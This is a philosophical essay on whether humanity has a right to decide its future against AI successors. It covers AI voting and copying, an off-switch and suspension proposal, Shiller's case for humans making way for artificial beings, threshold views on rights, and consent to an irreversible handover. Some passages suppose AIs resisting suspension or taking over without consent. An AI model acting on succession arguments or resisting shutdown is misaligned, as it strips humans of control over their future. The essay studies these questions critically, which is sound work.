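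*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* describes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that human values have shifted dramatically, mainly through competition, chance and economic, social and technological change, and much less through rational reflection. A devout farmer from 1600 might find modern Amsterdam almost as alien as any machine. Even without AI, people ten generations from now might have values very different from ours.

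This is a strong reply to anyone who opposes AI successors because they want the future to share their values. It also casts doubt on the idea that each generation endorses the changes that follow, since children often approve of changes their parents deplored. It is weaker against appeals to attachment, because grandparents rarely disown their grandchildren over their opinions. It is weakest against a right to self-determination, because people still have an interest in having a say after their opinions change.

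### When AIs want to govern themselves

Most of the reasons for humanity's right don't depend on anything that only humans could have. If AIs had an interest in a say over their future, had built institutions together, or had owners who could delete them at will, the same reasons would seem to give them a right too.

Much would depend on what AI successors wanted. Digital minds, meaning computer systems with a welfare of their own, could be willing servants, content to be owned, denied a vote and switched off. Self-determining digital minds would object to all this, as most people would.

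Companies might create the second kind because customers wanted them. A widow might find no comfort in a replica of her husband that agreed with everything she said, and people who uploaded themselves would hardly want to wake up as property. Some developers might also think it wrong to make a being that has no wish to be free. The desire for freedom could also arise by accident, if AIs found that being free helped them achieve their long-term goals.

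Humans might then lose control by granting AIs rights out of fairness. A court could decide that nobody may own such a mind, and a legislature could let it earn wages, hold property and eventually vote. It might not become rich, because competition from its own copies could keep its wages low. But copying would increase AIs' voting power. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, warns that software with civil rights could reproduce almost without limit and make human votes inconsequential, "leading to the loss of self-determination for people".

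The symmetry between humans and AIs does not by itself justify this result. Kenya's independence gave Kenyans no right to govern Britain. A right to self-determination prohibits AI rule over humans for the same reason it prohibits human rule over self-determining AIs. The right might not apply to every population of AIs. A million digital minds that worked for different companies and had never cooperated politically would not be a people on Stilz's account, although each might have rights as an individual.

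The harder problem is what to do when both groups live under the same laws. If AIs can't vote, the society resembles apartheid. If they can, and they greatly outnumber humans, humans are like the annexed Libyans in Stilz's example. (Whether AIs' greater capacity for welfare would strengthen their claim is a separate question.)

### Separate governments, shared governments and copies

One solution is to give each group its own territory. Humans might keep Earth and digital minds the rest of the solar system. Visitors to either territory could work and trade there but not vote. Moravec proposed an early version for humans who wanted to grow far beyond normal human limits. They would give up their legal standing as human beings, including the vote, their income from the state and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up home in space and complete freedom there.

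People who choose to emigrate on these terms may have no complaint. But if humans assigned AIs to Mars, that would be more like apartheid South Africa assigning Black citizens to "homelands" so that it could deny them political rights elsewhere. Separation could also divide families, since an uploaded woman might have a husband and children on Earth. And it would not make the two sides equal. Moravec expected space to develop much faster than Earth, and thought the beings there might routinely absorb humans who arrived late. People who stayed on Earth would then depend on the restraint of much stronger neighbours. Young objects to the relationship between the United States and Mexico on the same grounds.

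If humans and AIs use the same cities and power stations, shared institutions would suit them better than separate ones. Such institutions need not give the larger group control. In Belgium, for example, certain laws need a majority among both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of parliament. A human chamber and an AI chamber could each have a veto over basic questions, such as who may alter whose mind, so that neither group could decide the other's future alone. If there were more AIs than humans, an individual AI's vote would then count for less than a human's, which is a real loss of equality.

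Limits on copying could reduce this problem. Governments could forbid copying without permission, though people would be outraged if a government rationed human births to protect an electoral majority. A limit on votes is easier to defend. A human child takes about eighteen years to reach voting age and by then may well disagree with her parents, whereas a copy could vote the same way as the original a day after it was made. Governments could make new copies wait several years to vote, or have them share a vote until their opinions diverged.

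Officials would still have to decide what to count as one person. Alexander and Simon (2026) note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that one language model can run as billions of short-lived, overlapping instances, none of which has the lasting identity needed to keep a promise or answer for a crime. A robot that kept all its memories and did all its thinking in its own body, and that nobody could back up, would be easier to count.

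### Rights with an off-switch

Alexander and Simon mainly address a different conflict, between an AI's right to exist and people's right to safety. Some opponents of AI rights fear that such rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply, mostly from US law, that an AI could have fundamental rights and still be required to have an off-switch.

They would grant full personhood only to AIs that met most of a demanding list of criteria, such as autonomy, lasting identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises, and they think current language models fall short. An AI person would plausibly have a right to continued existence. Deleting it would infringe that right, but suspending it with all its data intact would only restrict its liberty, much as quarantine restricts a patient's. Suspension would be milder than quarantine in one respect, because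 the AI would not get bored or age.

Under the proposal, a trusted AI that was not a person would watch for signs of danger and suspend any AI person that showed them. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative the AI had chosen in advance would speak for it. The government might have to justify the suspension regularly, since a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion. Alexander and Simon argue that an AI that could count on a fair review and an eventual restart would have less reason to resist. That is plausible if the AI believes the promise, but a sufficiently dangerous AI might prefer not to rely on it. They also admit that detaining AIs for what they might do is controversial.

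The proposal balances the safety of people against the rights of individual AIs, but it doesn't settle who should govern. A population of law-abiding AIs could pass every safety review and still outvote humans on everything. If AI persons ran the government and filled the board, the off-switch would protect humans only as long as those AIs allowed it to.

Alexander and Simon think AI-controlled companies need no special off-switch, because the state can already dissolve a company. But Yampolskiy cites the legal scholar LoPucki's point that an algorithm running a company could set up copies in several countries, and a court that closed one would leave the others in business. Yampolskiy thought that laws excluding AIs from legal personhood might be desirable but were unlikely to pass. Since then, according to Alexander and Simon, several US states have enacted or proposed such laws, and the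 Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute led in March 2026, has called for a ban on AI personhood. These laws could not settle whether AIs have moral rights, but they could stop AIs from gaining political power through a quirk of company law while people are still deciding.

### Not creating the rival

Humans could avoid the conflict by not creating self-determining digital minds. Not creating them would wrong nobody, but once they existed they could have strong claims. Alexander and Simon do not advocate building such minds and offer their proposal as a plan B in case a ban fails.

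If humanity has a right to keep its future open, a developer might infringe it just by creating a population whose legitimate claims would close that future. Suppose one of the twelve households moved five hundred homeless people into the shared garden and then declared that it would be cruel to evict them. That might well be true, and the others might have to make room for the newcomers, who would have done nothing wrong. But the other households could still blame the one that had made this decision for everyone.

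Developers could instead build only willing servants. Moravec defended this on the grounds that enslaving a human takes force, whereas a robot could enjoy serving. But if AIs altered humans to like being ruled, most people would not accept those humans' contentment as consent. A defender can answer that the altered humans would have lost aims they already had, while the servants never had any others. This is a real difference, but the same reasoning would also excuse someone who bred humans to be servile. Servants that could learn and revise their preferences might also stop being willing. Humans would then face the claims they had hoped to avoid, from AIs they already depended on.

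## Whether the successors' greater value could override the right

AI successors could have much better lives than humans do even if they had no right to rule them. Faggella and others think humanity should let such beings replace it. If a future full of them would be so valuable, humanity's right to self-determination might hold in ordinary circumstances but be overridden when enough happiness was at stake.

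### Shiller's argument for making way

The most careful case for making way is Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It has five steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
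3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who comes to exist.
4. Resources are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. So once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

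Shiller defends the third step by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that nobody should gain a little by making future generations much worse off. This principle explains why it is wrong to heat the planet for profit, even though a different energy policy would cause different people to be born. Such cases are choices between a happier population and a less happy one. Shiller infers that if it is wrong to choose the less happy population for a small gain, people should also choose the happier one when that requires only a small sacrifice.

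Someone who believes in rights can resist this inference. On Feinberg's view, people who grow up in a ruined climate have grounds to complain, whereas artificial beings whom nobody builds do not. Shiller objects to this kind of asymmetry because almost every important policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad ones counted, people could do almost nothing. This is a good reason to give future benefits some weight, but it doesn't show that they weigh as much as harms.

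The fourth step resembles the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who can choose among possible children should have the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon. One might object that hardship gives human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever hardships improve a life, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount by luck. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that paying off their debts will mean more to them. Another objection is that the world would be less varied without humans. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

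Shiller does not propose to force replacement on anyone, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller leaves open whether humanity has a duty to replace itself, and concludes only that doing so would be the "good and decent thing". People may still have a right to go on having human children.

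Shiller's conclusion is therefore compatible with humanity's right. Similarly, giving a kidney to a stranger who needs it is good, but a surgeon may not take one from somebody who refuses. The right conflicts with the argument only if someone keeps Shiller's premises but drops the restriction on force, for example because billions of better lives seem too important to wait for consent.

The premise that replacement would do people little harm is also doubtful. Shiller judges the harm to the last humans mainly by whether they would be comfortable and have company. If people also care about having a say in the future, losing it harms them even if they are never lonely. Shiller might call this concern a bias, since the paper compares attachment to one's species with attachment to one's race or sex. But people can want a say without thinking their own species is better.

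### How far a right resists a larger sum

The twelve households may refuse the developer, no matter how many visitors would enjoy a finer garden, but they cannot reasonably refuse to let the fire engine in. So only some results seem important enough to override a right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes several views about what to do when respecting a moral constraint would be disastrous. On an absolute view, no amount of good justifies breaking the constraint. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. On a threshold view, the constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become dire enough, and then the right act depends on the consequences. It might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. On a third view, the constraint is one reason among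 others and any stronger reason outweighs it, though whoever breaks it may still owe an apology or compensation.

Some invented figures can illustrate how these views apply to succession. Let the total welfare of humanity's future be 1, and suppose that AI successors could replace humanity without its consent and have a future with 10, 1,000 or a million times as much welfare. The gains would be 9, 999 and 999,999. Suppose also that a right that only adds weight counts for 100, and that a right with a threshold gives way to any gain above 10,000.

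| Is the takeover permissible? | 10 times | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right that adds weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right with a threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Absolute right | No | No | No |

The second and third rows differ only because of the figures chosen for them. Treating the right as a weight differs more importantly from treating it as a simple threshold when there is more than one way to proceed. Suppose a complete takeover would produce 1,000,000 units of welfare, and leaving humans in charge of their own affairs would produce 999,950. If the right has a weight of 100, the extra 50 units do not justify the takeover. If it has a simple threshold, it no longer counts once the threshold is passed, so the successors may take over completely for those 50 units. That seems wrong. Even in an emergency, firefighters should use the road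 if it is nearly as quick as driving over the flower beds. A sensible threshold view would therefore still require the successors to infringe the right as little as possible.

An absolute right has the opposite problem. It would forbid AIs to govern for even a week without humanity's agreement, even if this were the only way to stop a plague from killing everyone. The right could include an exception for plagues, but it would need other exceptions too, and each would require deciding how bad an emergency must be.

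Rumbold, a philosopher at University College London, argues that how stringent a right is depends on what kind of right it is. If so, humanity's right could be very hard to override when succession is irreversible, but much easier to override when humans would soon regain control.

### Numbers that grow without limit

A population that can copy itself could eventually exceed any finite threshold. Conklin (2023) points out in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* that only the supply of computing resources limits how many duplicates of an AI people can make. If the threshold were 10,000 and the successors' total welfare were 9,000, they could run more copies of themselves until they passed it. They could pass a threshold of a billion in the same way, though it would take longer.

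A commenter on the forum post *It's OK to be biased towards humans* imagines somebody who wants a certain policy and simulates a trillion minds designed to suffer greatly unless it passes. The commenter calls this moral blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar puzzle about torture. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold that would justify torture, it might seem permissible to pull another person into danger so that torture can be used to save everyone.

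A defender could refuse to count welfare that someone has created in order to pass the threshold. This deals with blackmail, but not with successors who become numerous for innocent reasons. The defender could also cap how much additional welfare can matter. But then the trillionth happy AI would count for almost nothing, which is hard to accept if its life is as good as the first one's.

A better answer distinguishes disasters from missed benefits. The fire engine rescues people who would otherwise burn, and the usual examples of thresholds also involve people who would otherwise die. If humanity declines to create successors, the world might contain a million times less happiness than it could have, but that is not a disaster for anyone who lives in it. On this view, the developer's case never becomes like the fire engine's, however many visitors the new garden would attract, and none of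 the three gains in the table would override the right.

Someone who thinks that missing out on a happy life is as bad as losing one will reject this distinction. Even for those who accept it, the distinction protects humanity's right best before anyone creates the successors. If a trillion AIs already existed and would die unless they controlled the world's power stations, they would be like the people in the burning building, and their numbers would matter.

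### Hong's group prioritarianism

Some answers to Shiller do not rely on rights. Conklin argues that even if people had a duty to create very happy AIs, other considerations would override that duty, because making ever more of them would damage the environment and exhaust the rare metals the AIs needed to survive. But this argument depends on how efficient AIs become and whether they could find metals elsewhere.

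Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, accepts for the sake of argument that AIs could be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a creature in 1974 and called it a utility monster. Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten "supers", each with 100 times the human's well-being. Replacing one human with ten supers increases both total and average well-being. If each replacement makes the world better, then the world is best once everyone has been replaced, one person at a time.

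Giving priority to the worst off does not prevent this. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they still count ten very happy lives as better than one fairly happy life. Hong therefore gives priority to groups. If *s* stands for the supers and *h* for humans, the goodness of an outcome X is:

O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ))

Here x is a group's share of the resources, and w converts that share into the group's total well-being. The function g rises more and more slowly, so extra well-being matters less when a group already has a lot of it. Hong's main example uses the square root for g. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each produces 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 for supers.

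| Humanity's share | Value from humans | Value from supers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 223.6 | 230.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 316.1 | 316.4 |
| 0% | 0 | 316.2 | 316.2 |

The best outcome gives humanity about 0.1 per cent of the resource, which would be an area about the size of Bangladesh if the resource were the earth's land. This outcome is only slightly better than giving humanity nothing, so a small extra benefit from removing humans altogether could make removing them the better option. If supers were only ten times as efficient as humans, humanity's share would rise to about 9 per cent. If they were a million times as efficient, it would fall to 0.0001 per cent, a little less land than Liechtenstein has.

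If g is a logarithm instead, humanity gets half, even if the supers' efficiency grows without limit. Multiplying the supers' well-being by a million, for example, then adds the same amount to the total however the resources are divided, so it does not change which division is best. But Hong presents a family of views and does not show which function is correct, and the choice could determine whether humanity gets half the world or an area the size of Liechtenstein.

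The formula also needs a restriction, because otherwise people could improve the world just by dividing a group. A population with 1,000 units of well-being contributes about 31.6 under the square root. If slight oppression of bald people split that population into two groups with 490 and 500 units, the groups would together contribute about 44.5. Hong avoids this by holding that outcomes containing different groups cannot be ranked. This implies that creating supers does not make the world better, but also that creating a group through oppression does not make it worse.

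This restriction affects what the theory implies about replacing all of humanity. Hong compares three futures: humans alone, humans and supers together, and supers after humans have died out. The second is better than the third, since humanity already exists and so belongs to both. But the first has no supers, so the theory cannot rank it against either of the others. If the two groups could not live together and people had to choose between a human future and complete replacement, the theory would give them no reason to prefer the human one.

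One objection Hong considers is that the formula's result depends entirely on how one divides people into groups. If humans and AIs were a single family, as Moravec's phrase "children of our minds" suggests, the formula would no longer protect humans. Hong proposes that a division matters if it helps explain large differences in well-being, but adds that intuitions about fair distribution must also guide the choice. Someone who already sees AIs as humanity's children could therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

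Another objection is that the theory would make history matter in strange ways. The happiness of the ancient Egyptians might affect whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian today or to somebody else. Hong accepts this because reparations for past injustice also depend on history. The theory can also favour adding one fairly contented member to a tiny royal family over doubling the well-being of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Hong suggests calculating a group's well-being differently or accepting the result, since a rule that always favoured the worst-off masses might give everything to insects.

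The formula's main limitation on the question of self-determination is that it counts only well-being. If AIs gave humans half the earth, kept them very happy there and made every decision for them, the outcome would score as well as one in which equally happy humans governed themselves.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to them, and not just for the amount of value it contains. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, this person wrongly treats the statue as a mere vessel for beauty. By the same reasoning,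 Shiller's argument treats humanity as a vessel for happiness, to be discarded when a larger one becomes available. This application to humanity is a reconstruction.

Like Frick's view that humanity has value for its own sake, Cohen's view gives people a reason to preserve humanity without giving humanity a right. It is also unclear how strong that reason is, because even if it seems wrong to destroy a statue for a slightly better one, that does not settle whether to give up humanity for a future a million times better. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) adds that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a kind of value. Humanity's long history would then count in its favour, since new AIs could not have the same history, but enough happiness could still outweigh that value.

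Nebel raises a problem for Cohen's principle that matters more for succession. Suppose Averroes had forged the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, and people could recover the original only by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle protects the forgery because it exists and has some value. It gives no reason to bring back the original. If AIs had already taken over and built a valuable civilisation, the principle would likewise favour keeping it. A right to self-determination can survive a takeover, as the Timorese claim to independence survived twenty years of Indonesian rule.

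Nebel proposes instead that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, people have reason to preserve it when being preserved is good for it. This clearly applies to individual people, but it applies to humanity only if things can go well or badly for humanity itself, as Johnson believes and Feinberg denies.

### Taking humanity's side

Many successionists would call any preference for humanity speciesism. *Science and Speciesism* reports that the philosopher Peter Singer took the term from Richard Ryder and defined it in 1975 as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The charge is that "because she is human" is no better a reason than "because he is white".

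The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that people can favour humans because humans matter more to them, without thinking that humans matter more to the universe. The universe has no point of view, so nothing matters to it. People who hear that human beings are in a burning building try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

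Williams also thinks this attitude differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Another difference is that animals cannot ask for a justification, so the only question is how humans should treat them. But this difference would disappear if AIs could argue their own case. Williams recognises this when he imagines intelligent aliens, and says it would be a serious mistake to think the only question was how to treat them.

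In one of Williams's examples, the aliens are benevolent and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes conflict, so they plan to painlessly remove human prejudices and some of humanity's other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist out of loyalty to humanity, much as Basques might resist assimilation. Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans. He doubts that the collaborators could object without relying on the prejudice they had rejected, and thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

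Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Savulescu. Savulescu argues that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason, and that species membership is as arbitrary as having certain chromosomes. He imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon. Most of us would not care much, which suggests that species is not what matters to us. Grau replies that our everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and would include the silicon people. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the boundary less clear, because if silicon people can be human in this sense, an AI that a family has brought up might be too.

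Another objection, from the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, is that critics of speciesism do not need the universe's point of view either, because humans can judge from their own point of view that they are not more important than other beings. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is intelligible, but not that everyone ought to feel it.

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that it is better to admit to a bias towards humans than to make human worth depend on intelligence, because anyone who accepts that standard will have to give way when something more intelligent comes along. The post allows that future humans may choose to entrust their future to an AI.

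### Reasons for someone who is not on humanity's side

Loyalty to humanity gives humans, but not AIs, a reason to oppose succession. Williams seems to accept this, at least when survival is at stake. He quotes the philosopher Max Stirner's remark that a man who strikes down an attacking tiger defends himself, not his right.

A right to self-determination is supposed to give outsiders a reason to respect it too. Somebody from Seville can believe that the Basques should have a say in their own future without loving Basque culture or thinking it better than any other. Similarly, an AI that would object if humans ruled it without its consent can see why humans object to being ruled by AIs. The charge of speciesism has much less force against this right, because it does not depend on ranking humans above anyone else, and AIs who met the same conditions could have the same kind of right.

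Whether an impartial observer would respect the right depends on what impartiality means. An observer who adds up everyone's welfare would value the right only to the extent that having a say makes people better off. But impartiality can also mean applying the same principles to everyone. A referee is impartial because she applies the same rules to both teams, and awarding the match to the team with more supporters would not make her more impartial.

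Williams warns that principles humans shared with aliens might not protect human peculiarities, since the aliens might have good evidence that tolerating those peculiarities leads to injustice. Self-determination offers more protection than tolerance, because a group does not need outsiders to approve of how it lives. It would not protect humans who used their independence to torture digital minds, but most people would not want it to.

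It is unclear whether every AI would have a reason to respect the right. As Grau explains, Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to it. If this is also true of AIs, an AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi may have no reason to let humans govern themselves. Savulescu thinks some reasons do not depend on motivation, such as the reason to relieve another person's pain, and the reason to respect self-determination might be another. But even if the pi AI had this reason, it might ignore it. The right is therefore more likely to influence the people who build AIs, most of whom already believe that their own countries should govern themselves.

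## Who could exercise the right or give it up

If humanity has a right to decide its own future, nobody may impose AI succession on it, but humanity might still choose succession for itself. Similarly, households that own a garden together can either refuse to sell it to a developer or agree to sell it, and international law lets a people join another state instead of becoming independent.

Humans would be exercising the right if they delegated tasks to AIs they could dismiss, but they would be giving it up if they handed over control irreversibly. Authority to delegate a task does not include authority to give up control of it permanently. For example, a city council may lease out the café in a public park even if it has no power to sell the park.

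### Five ways to decide

Suppose AI successors offer to govern the world permanently and keep everyone comfortable. Of eight billion people, 60 per cent, or 4.8 billion, want to accept, and the other 3.2 billion want to refuse. The table is a reconstruction that compares five decision rules for this case.

| Who decides | Does the handover go ahead? | What happens to the 3.2 billion opponents? |
|---|---|---|
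| A world majority | Yes | They lose their say in the future |
| States acting together | It depends on governments | They keep their say only if enough governments refuse |
| Each people separately | It depends on where supporters live | They keep their say if they are a majority at home and the AIs stay out |
| Every person, by veto | No | Any one of them can block it |
| A trustee for the unborn | Only if the trustee agrees | The trustee may protect them, but does not act for them |

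A world majority vote would treat all voters equally, but not everybody could vote. About 2.4 billion people are under eighteen. If 60 per cent of adults voted yes, they would make up only about 42 per cent of humanity, and children would live with the result longest. Majority rule is fair to the losing side partly because it can win a later vote, which an irreversible handover would rule out. In 1948, 52 per cent of voters in Newfoundland chose to join Canada. The other 48 per cent lost their bid for a separate country, but unlike opponents of a handover, they could still vote in Canada and campaign to leave it.

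States could decide by treaty or through the United Nations, but one vote per state represents people very unequally. The 129 smallest UN members form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly but have less than a tenth of the world's population. States could therefore approve a handover that most people opposed, or reject one that most people wanted.

Le Bris warns that a universal body created to protect mankind's rights could become a "global Leviathan" serving whoever dominated it. She also considers a more modest body, confined to one field, that could defend one of mankind's rights but could not claim to embody mankind. A body might likewise have authority to defend humanity's right against succession but not to waive it. The law of the sea makes a similar distinction, since the International Seabed Authority may license mining but cannot give away the resources themselves, which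 under the convention are "not subject to alienation".

If each people decided separately, the result would depend on where the 4.8 billion supporters lived. If 60 per cent of every people were in favour, every people would accept, and the 3.2 billion opponents would be outvoted at home. If supporters and opponents lived in different countries, the opponents could keep human government, but only if the AIs governing other countries left them alone. Otherwise, every people could object that its neighbours were giving away its self-government along with their own, and even Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, could stop the handover.

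That is a great deal of power for ten thousand people, but Tuvalu would be protecting only its own self-government, and the others could go ahead once they found a form of handover that left Tuvalu out. This rule also fits the federal version of humanity's right, which peoples hold jointly. It seems the best of the five for a reversible handover.

A personal veto would in practice rule out any handover that affected everyone. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance of all eight billion agreeing would be about one in 3,000. Co-owners of a house face a milder version of this problem. In many countries one of them can block a sale, but the others can ask a court to divide the property. Similarly, people don't need a collective decision about the future where each group can follow its own choice. If 4.8 billion people stopped having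 children, the other 3.2 billion could carry on the species.

A trustee could speak for people who are not yet born. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later, which shows how easily the living can dismiss such a trustee. At four births a second, about 126 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, 26 times as many as favour the handover. The trustee could not know whether they would want the handover, so it would have very little basis for agreeing to an irreversible one and good reason to refuse, since refusing would keep the choice open for them.

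### Free, informed and given beforehand

Consent can be invalid even if the right decision-maker gives it. The UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, which is not legally binding, forbids governments to relocate a community without its "free, prior and informed consent". Consent to succession by AI should meet at least the same conditions.

Consent to replacement is not free if people are afraid to refuse or if the successors have manipulated them. For example, if AIs already ran the power stations and the food supply, people might vote yes because they feared what would happen if they voted no. A vote held after the AIs had taken over would not be prior consent, although it might show that people had come to accept their situation.

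Consent must be both informed and given beforehand, but these requirements conflict. Nobody can know what living under the successors would be like before they exist, and by the time they have governed long enough for people to judge, it may be too late to refuse. A trial period would help if humans could end it in practice, but they might forget how to run hospitals and courts in the meantime.

One might reply that no big decision is fully informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, change people so much that they cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like. People still treat the choice to have a child as valid. The law also lets people consent to irreversible operations, sometimes with added precautions. In the United States, for example, patients must usually wait thirty days after signing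 the consent form before a publicly funded sterilisation.

By analogy, an irreversible handover might require several votes, perhaps a generation apart. But unlike the patient, who decides about her own body and can learn from thousands of earlier patients, humanity would have no earlier cases to learn from, and most of the people affected would not have consented.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

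Even if every living person gave free and informed consent to replacement beforehand, an argument in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) might invalidate their decision. Mill thought society should let adults run their own lives, even badly, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The reason for respecting his choices is his liberty, and by this choice he gives up all future use of it. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

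Mill's argument against voluntary slavery, reconstructed to apply to humanity, is that people's interest in having a say cannot justify a decision that ends their say for ever. The successors' kindness would make no difference, because Mill's reasoning also applies to a kind slave owner.

Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. People also make other choices they can't undo, such as selling a family home or having a leg amputated, but those choices leave them free to make nearly all their later decisions. A people that permanently joins another state keeps a share in governing it, as the Newfoundlanders did. Under Mill's argument, humans could therefore permanently accept a government they share with AIs, but not one in which they have no part.

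A better objection is that people sometimes have good reason to restrict their own freedom. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. Humans who feared that they would destroy themselves with engineered viruses might similarly want AIs to overrule them. But the sailors untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the Sirens. His example supports handing over control only while the danger lasts, with some reliable way of taking it back.

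Mill's argument does not apply to voluntary extinction, which leaves nobody behind to be unfree. It therefore implies that everyone alive could together choose to be the last generation, but could not choose to let AIs govern their descendants forever. Only the second choice leaves descendants who must live with it, which makes this difference less odd than it looks.

### Jefferson on binding later generations

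Thomas Jefferson thought no generation could bind the next. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but must not spoil it for those who come later. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about nineteen years later. He concluded that constitutions, laws and public debts should expire after that period, because they would then reflect the will of people who had mostly died.

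Madison replied that later generations may benefit from a debt, as Americans did from the debts that paid for their independence, and that constantly expiring laws would make government unstable. He also suggested that people who do not repeal an old law can be taken to accept it. Madison's view has prevailed in practice, since Americans still live under a constitution written in 1787. But silence suggests acceptance only if people could have objected effectively. An irreversible handover would remove that possibility, so this argument would not justify it. Jefferson went further, arguing that even a power to repeal laws was not enough, because repeal is so hard in practice.

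More recent philosophers have continued this dispute. In *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023), Alessandro Ferrara argues that the sovereign people includes past and future citizens as well as living ones, so today's voters have no authority to give away what they share with the rest. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka starts from individual rights instead. He argues that each generation is entitled to as good a share of the world's resources as earlier ones had, which limits the political conditions that the dead can attach to land. Neither was writing about AI, but both views count against a permanent handover, whether humanity is one lasting community or a succession of separate generations.

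Every generation makes some irreversible choices for later ones. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo, and later generations had no say in it. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot make a choice illegitimate. But a permanent handover would remove later people's power to decide, whereas the loss of the dodo removed only one thing they might have made decisions about.

Refusing the successors would also affect later generations. People dying of cancer in 2100 might wish their grandparents had accepted. But if the offer were still open, they could accept it themselves. Refusal would then leave later generations a choice that a permanent handover would not, which favours refusal or a handover that each generation must renew. This argument is weaker if the offer is available only once, and it fails if humanity would not survive without the successors' help.

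### What people have said

Nobody has held a worldwide vote on succession, but many people have expressed views on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

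The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the statement had more than 50,000 signatories, including prominent people on both the left and the right. The statement would require public support even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, so public support is a separate condition from safety. But it doesn't specify how much support would be enough, or whether support from people outside the country that built the system would count.

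Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that no developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute's survey covered only adults in the United States, 2,000 of them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

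Sixty-four per cent rejected developing superhuman AI under current conditions, 16 per cent supported it and another 16 per cent had ambiguous views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 per cent into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would allow it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Fewer than a third therefore rejected it regardless of safeguards, so Aguirre's "unacceptable" overstates the result.

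In the same survey, 65 per cent of respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent said the same of possible human extinction. Losing control therefore seems to trouble about as many Americans as extinction does. Slightly more, 67 per cent, thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it. Respondents had just read a description of the technology and the controversy about it, so their answers may not reflect settled opinions.

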